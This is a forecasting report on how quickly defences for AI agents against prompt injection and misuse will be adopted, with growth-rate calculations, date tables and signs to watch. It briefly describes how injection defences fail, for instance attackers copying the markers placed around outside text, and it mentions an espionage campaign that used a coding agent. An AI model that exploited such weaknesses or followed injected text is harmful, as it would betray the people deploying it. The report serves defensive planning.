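If organisations had adopted existing tools as fast as they adopted firewalls, half would have limited their agents' permissions by 2024. Only about a third of large organisations did so in 2026. Limits on agents' permissions have therefore spread more slowly than firewalls did, at least if the count starts in 2022.

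For existing tools, a forecaster can do better by starting from the share measured in 2026 and applying the growth rates of past defences. Firewalls in Norwegian enterprises and HTTPS page loads both had a logistic growth rate of about 0.55 a year. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) among Okta's users managed only 0.14. A rate midway between them, in proportional terms, is

√(0.55 × 0.14) ≈ 0.28 a year,

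which is close to the 0.27 for staff certificates. At that rate, going from one third to nine in ten takes

ln(9 / 0.5) / 0.28 ≈ 10.3 years,

so nine in ten would have the safeguard in 2037. The fast rate gives 2032 and the slow one gives 2047.

### Which past case each safeguard resembles

Separate identities for each agent should spread faster than MFA did, although both control who can log in. MFA spread slowly largely because people had to enrol and take an extra step at every login, which isn't a burden for software. As with a firewall, the owner also benefits without waiting for anybody else to act, but first has to find all the agents.

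Logging is similar. A platform that runs agents already handles their tool calls and can record them for every customer.

Permissions and isolation are more like zero trust. The customer has to decide what each agent needs and which systems it may reach, because a supplier can't make those decisions. Zero trust is the closest match, but it has no reliable growth rate of its own.

Agent designs that separate the plan from the data resemble parameterised queries, the remedy for SQL injection. Both prevent outside text from becoming a command, and developers have to build both into each application. Programmers were slow to adopt parameterised queries, so the comparison is discouraging.

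A model that resists injection by itself would spread as the Windows firewall did after Microsoft turned it on through an update in 2004. Customers would get the protection when they moved to the new model. It is unclear whether the protection would work well enough, and the four histories provide little evidence on that.

### Reasons to expect faster adoption

The best reason to expect agent safeguards to spread quickly is that a few suppliers can change the defaults for a great many agents. Google and Microsoft both did this for earlier defences, and there are signs that agent suppliers may do the same. OpenAI has added a Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT that blocks the step in which an attacker gets data out, according to the news site devtake. Users have to turn it on, though, as they did with Windows XP's firewall from 2001 to 2004.

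No supplier controls the whole system, either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides responsibility for agent security among model developers, companies that deploy agents, hosts of outside services, tool makers and users. A developer can make its model more resistant by default, but can't narrow the permissions a customer has granted in its own payroll system.

Existing tools also speed adoption. TinyFish's *Identity vendors rush agent IAM products in January* lists products for agents that Microsoft, Qualys and Exabeam released within a few weeks of one another in early 2026. A company that already uses Microsoft's login service, for example, can add agents to it without choosing a new supplier, which removes a delay that firewall buyers faced before 1994.

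A weaker argument is that AI is spreading fast, so its defences will too. Security Point Break's *AI is Recreating Cloud’s Identity Mess in Months, Not Years* (2026) reports estimates from a conference talk of how long several technologies took to reach about 40% adoption. Generative AI took two years, compared with five for the internet, ten for cloud computing and 12 for the personal computer. If defences kept pace with the technology they protect, the lags for agents would be much shorter than the old ones.

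But fast adoption of a technology increases the need for a defence and does little to supply it. The internet was one of the faster technologies on that list, and HTTPS still took 22 years from its first release to reach half of page loads. The speakers quoted in Security Point Break took the figures as a warning that companies will create a mess of unmanaged agent accounts several times faster than they did with cloud services.

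AI may also speed up the research. OpenAI already trains its models against an automated attacker, and newer models resist injection better than older ones. But AI also helps attackers. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent for nearly every stage of an espionage campaign. It is hard to say which side gains more, so the dates below include no adjustment for AI's effect on research.

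### Reasons to expect delay

Injection has no complete remedy and may never have one. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". Schneier and Barath Raghavan, also quoted by Willison (2025), argue that each proposed fix gives attackers something new to exploit. For instance, if developers put markers around outside text, attackers can include the markers in their own text.

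Both quotations are from 2025, and models have improved a good deal since. The quotations also set a higher standard than a workable defence has to meet. OpenAI compares prompt injection to phishing, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be solved*. If that comparison is right, protection will consist of partial measures that owners have to maintain, and the share of agents with adequate protection could fall whenever attackers find a better method.

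Safeguards also spread slowly because they make agents less useful. Gartner (2026) advises software managers to treat an agent as a "no-go zone" if it can read sensitive data, take in untrusted content and communicate with outsiders, all in the same flow. The advice is sound, but an email assistant does all three, and companies that followed the advice would have to give up many of the agents they most want. CaMeL allows some of these jobs, but it makes agents complete fewer tasks.

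Agents also change too quickly for some controls. Security Point Break covered a session in which a security manager at Box said that a coding agent can install 10 or 15 extensions in a day. A list of permissions approved in the morning may be out of date by the evening. Firewalls and certificates protected machines and sites that stayed much the same for months.

Companies may deploy agents faster than they add controls. In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that the average Fortune 500 company would have more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. It also found that only 13% of organisations thought they had the right governance for agents. Gartner (2026) expects spending on securing AI to reach $4.8 billion in 2027, 68.7% more than in 2026, and $7.7 billion in 2028. Spending would therefore grow to about 2.7 times its 2026 level by 2028, while the number of agents at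 the average Fortune 500 company would multiply by more than 10,000 between 2025 and 2028.

Spending doesn't have to grow as fast as the number of agents, since firewall revenue in the 1990s also grew far more slowly than the number of firewalls. But securing agents one at a time won't work at this rate. A company that reviewed 10,000 a year would have covered 30,000 after three years, or 20% of the 150,000 agents.

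The same growth makes defaults more powerful. If the number of agents rises steadily to Gartner's figure, fewer than 1% of the agents running in 2028 will be ones that exist today. Old equipment slowed the adoption of zero trust, and SQL injection persisted in old code, but a default for new agents would soon cover nearly all agents. Gartner's forecast may well be far too high, but the point would still hold with a hundredth of the growth.

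Organisations that are new to agents will also lower the average. In a survey from mid-2025, 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to within two years, according to Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*. If a third of that 17% gave their agents separate identities, but only a fifth of the next 43% did, the share of agent-using organisations with this safeguard would fall from 33% to 24%, even though none had removed it.

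### Do agents belong to any reference class?

The most serious objection to relying on the historical record is that agents are unlike anything in it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Traditional Technology Adoption Curve Doesn’t Work for AI* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI in general. It says that medical imaging took decades to go from X-rays to modern scanners, while AI models make large advances every three to six months, so people who expect years of gradual improvement are using an outdated mental model.

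This is right about capabilities, and it is a good reason to distrust any prediction of when a new defence will be invented. It is much less convincing about adoption. According to the same article, staff resist AI for reasons that include missing skills, tiredness with constant change, and unclear benefits. These ordinary human obstacles also slowed MFA.

*The Security Evolution of Core Technologies*, by projectvail, points out that personal computers, email, websites and messaging all began with almost no security and gained it by default as their use grew. Agents seem to be following the same path. The article lists only successes, though, and gives hardly any dates, so it supports the view that agents will eventually have better defaults but doesn't show when.

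Early evidence suggests that safeguards for AI agents are spreading no faster than firewalls did. We would expect them to spread faster if agents had broken the old pattern. Four years after a usable firewall appeared, 81% of the large organisations in the CSI/FBI survey had one. By comparison, 32.7% of large organisations gave agents only the access they needed four years after specialists recognised prompt injection.

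That comparison is a little unfair, because very few companies had agents in 2022. An Okta executive quoted by Security Point Break put the share using them at about 1% in early 2024 and 91% in late 2025. Gartner's figure for mid-2025 was 17%, so the share depends heavily on what counts as an agent. Counting from early 2024, permissions have had about two and a half years to spread. Firewalls had reached just over 60% of Internet sites two years after a usable product appeared, so permissions are still behind.

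Adoption may not be as slow as it was in the past, but anyone who expects it to be much faster has to point to a cause that hasn't yet taken effect. The only strong candidate is large suppliers changing their defaults.

### The dates

The adjustments change two inputs for the existing tools.

The starting shares are reduced because organisations overstate their controls and newcomers will lower the average. Identity and permissions start at 25% instead of a third. Logging starts at 20%, closer to the 12.5% for full tracing than to the 49% for auditing. Isolation starts at 15%, which is a guess because no survey measures it.

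The growth rates are higher for identity and logging because suppliers can switch these on. The middle rate rises from 0.28 to 0.40 a year and the fast rate from 0.55 to 0.80. MFA among Okta's users in South Korea grew at about 0.85 in its best year, so 0.80 is possible, though nobody has recorded a defence growing that fast for long. The slow rate stays at 0.14 because it covers the case where suppliers don't act. Permissions and isolation keep all three original rates.

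Identity safeguards, for example, start at 25% adoption, or one protected organisation for every three unprotected. Reaching 90% takes ln(9 × 3) / 0.40 = 8.2 years. Counting from the end of 2026, that is early 2035.

Designs and resistant models have no usable starting share. Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained* reports that 34.7% of organisations have dedicated defences against injection, but in the June review of 100 deployed agents only 11% withstood a single hostile document. The early dates for these two safeguards therefore use the firewall lags from the table above, and the late dates use the HTTPS lags. The middle dates again use the geometric mean of the two lags: √(2 × 22) ≈ 6.6 years to reach half and √(6 × 25) ≈ 12.2 years to reach nine in ten.

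Those middle dates then need adjusting by judgement. The date for designs moves three years later because they make agents less useful. The date for resistant models moves four years earlier because the models arrive with an update, but two of those years are added back because the defence may not hold up against independent attackers.

The results are this report's own calculation. Each cell gives the years by which there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching the milestone.

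| Safeguard | Half of agents | Nine in ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | 2028 / 2029 / 2034 | 2031 / 2035 / 2050 |
| Logging | 2028 / 2030 / 2036 | 2031 / 2035 / after 2050 |
| Limited permissions | 2028 / 2030 / 2034 | 2032 / 2038 / 2050 |
| Isolation | 2030 / 2033 / 2039 | 2034 / 2041 / after 2050 |
| Models and filters that resist injection | 2028 / 2031 / 2048 | 2032 / 2036 / after 2050 |
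| Designs that limit what injected text can do | 2031 / 2038 / after 2050 | 2035 / 2044 / after 2050 |

The starting shares describe organisations, while the table is about agents. Heavy users of agents are more likely to let them share credentials, which would make the dates for agents later. Defaults on large platforms would make them earlier. No data was available on the size of either effect, so the dates are calculated as if the two cancel out. The table also mostly reflects companies. Jagielski's *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* collected researchers' predictions about future attacks, and one researcher expected individual developers to be more vulnerable than companies, which review code and control their software more tightly.

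An agent needs more than one of these safeguards. Half of agents can't have all four existing tools until half have isolation, so the even-chance date for all four is 2033 at the earliest, and probably some years later.

The date for identity is earlier than the base rate suggests. If agents were a fifth case like the other four, the chance of reaching nine in ten within 12 years of recognition, or by 2034, would be 20%, whereas the calculation gives a little under 50%. The higher figure depends on the tools already existing and on suppliers being able to switch them on. If suppliers seem unlikely to act, the original rate of 0.28 is the better choice, and it moves the date with an even chance from 2035 to 2038.

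Changing the inputs one at a time shows which matter most. The table does this for limited permissions:

| Change | Even-chance year for nine in ten agents |
|---|---|
| None | 2038 |
| Starting share of one third | 2037 |
| Starting share of 15% | 2041 |
| Growth rate of 0.55, as for firewalls in Norway | 2032 |
| Growth rate of 0.14, as for MFA | 2050 |
| One in seven agents never gets the safeguard | never |

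Changing the growth rate moves the date by 18 years, while changing the starting share moves it by four. Unfortunately, the growth rate is the only input with no data behind it. The outcome in the last row is a real possibility, since DNSSEC has stalled at a far lower level, so the late dates for reaching nine in ten deserve little trust.

For the other two safeguards, the largest uncertainty is when a workable design will exist. For two of the six relevant past threats, a workable defence took 16 years or more to appear. If these safeguards take that long, one would arrive in 2038 or later. Even if it then spread as fast as firewalls did, it would not reach half of agents before the 2040s.

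### Published forecasts

Hardly anyone has published a forecast of the share of agents that will be protected. The closest is Gartner's (2026) prediction, made in March, that more than 50% of enterprises would use AI security platforms by 2028. These products monitor AI systems and apply rules to them in one place. The date is two years earlier than the even-chance date for permissions, but the two are compatible because a company can buy a platform and still give its agents too much access, just as many companies had a zero trust strategy that covered little of their network.

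Gartner also estimates how long each technology will take to reach mainstream adoption. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s 2026 AI Governance Hype Cycle and What CISOs Must Change* (2026) gives the estimates from July 2026:

| Technology | Gartner's wait for mainstream adoption | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| AI guardrails | under 2 years | by mid-2028 |
| AI agent identity | 2 to 5 years | mid-2028 to mid-2031 |
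| Zero trust data governance | 2 to 5 years | mid-2028 to mid-2031 |
| AI cybersecurity governance | 5 to 10 years | mid-2031 to mid-2036 |

The security company Straiker reports the same two to five years for agent security as a whole, in *Gartner just published the Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Security*. "Mainstream" isn't defined as a share of adopters, but if it means roughly half, Gartner's range for identity fits the calculated date of 2029. Gartner's date for guardrails is three years earlier than the calculated date for resistant models and filters, probably because installing a filter is quick, while the calculation requires the protection to work.

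Other Gartner forecasts are about money. Gartner (2025) expected "guardian agents", which supervise other agents and can block their actions, to take 10–15% of the market for agents by 2030. AI Era's *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)* gives a forecast that they will take 5–7% of spending on agents by 2028, up from under 1%. A single guardian could watch thousands of agents or only a few, so we can't tell from either figure what share of agents would be protected.

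Gartner's best-known prediction is that by 2028, 25% of enterprise breaches will trace back to the abuse of AI agents. Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back* reported it in December 2024, and *These are Gartner's top strategic technology trends for 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reported the same figure and year almost two years later. Agents changed a great deal in between, so the unchanged forecast probably doesn't follow the evidence closely and shouldn't be given much weight.

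Forecasting platforms offer even less. In a small market on the site Manifold, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, users forecast when a leading model that anyone can download will reliably resist both prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get past a model's rules). An old copy of the page shows a 51% chance by January 2027, 76% by January 2029 and 83% by January 2030.

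The market's 51% looks much too high with a month to go. A model counts only if it has been out for a while and researchers haven't published ways to break it, and PromptArmor has reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider. Only about seven people had traded. The market is also only about whether one such model will exist, and it could take years more for most agents to run on it.

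Journalists' round-ups are less specific. *5 Bold Predictions for AI Agent Security in 2027* (Jungco, 2026) collects experts' warnings about risks ranging from rogue agents to gaps in cyber insurance. Warnings like these may turn out to be right, but they can't be scored against an adoption share.

### Signs to watch

The dates depend most on the growth rate, so repeating an existing survey would provide the most useful new evidence. If EMA repeats its question about least access in August 2028, the figure would rise from 32.7% to 39% at the slow rate, 46% at the middle rate or 59% at the fast rate. A survey of about 200 respondents could distinguish the slow rate from the fast one, but not reliably from the middle one. Repeating it in 2027 would be too early to show much.

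| Sign | Threshold and deadline | Change to the even-chance dates |
|---|---|---|
| EMA's question on least access, asked again | 55% or more by August 2028 | Permissions reach nine in ten in about 2033 |
| The same question | 40% or less by August 2028 | Permissions reach nine in ten in about 2045 |
| The Model Context Protocol makes authorisation compulsory | In a revision published by the end of 2027 | Identity and permissions one to two years earlier |
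| A large supplier turns on a restriction like Lockdown Mode for all users | By the end of 2028 | Designs about three years earlier |
| A packaged design that separates plan from data | On sale by the end of 2028, with under five points of lost task success | If not, designs at least two years later |
| Independent attackers test the best-protected products | They break more than half of the scenarios by the end of 2027 | Resistant models at least two years later |
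| A government or large platform responds to the Binance theft | A binding rule on agents' access by October 2027 | Permissions about a year earlier |
| Cyber insurers ask about agents | Two large insurers refuse cover without limited permissions by the end of 2028 | Permissions about a year earlier |

The changes in the last column are judgements, except those for EMA's question, which come from the logistic curve. The changes also overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't simply add them up. For example, an insurer and a platform might both respond to the same theft.

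Incident counts are an ambiguous sign of how quickly protection is spreading. Gartner expects 15% of companies' generative AI applications to have at least one major security incident a year by 2029, up from 3% in 2025. On a logistic curve, that implies about 7% in 2027. A higher figure that year could mean that protection is spreading slowly, or only that agents are doing more important work and better logs are recording more of what goes wrong. A bad year could even bring the dates forward, if it persuades a large supplier to change its defaults.
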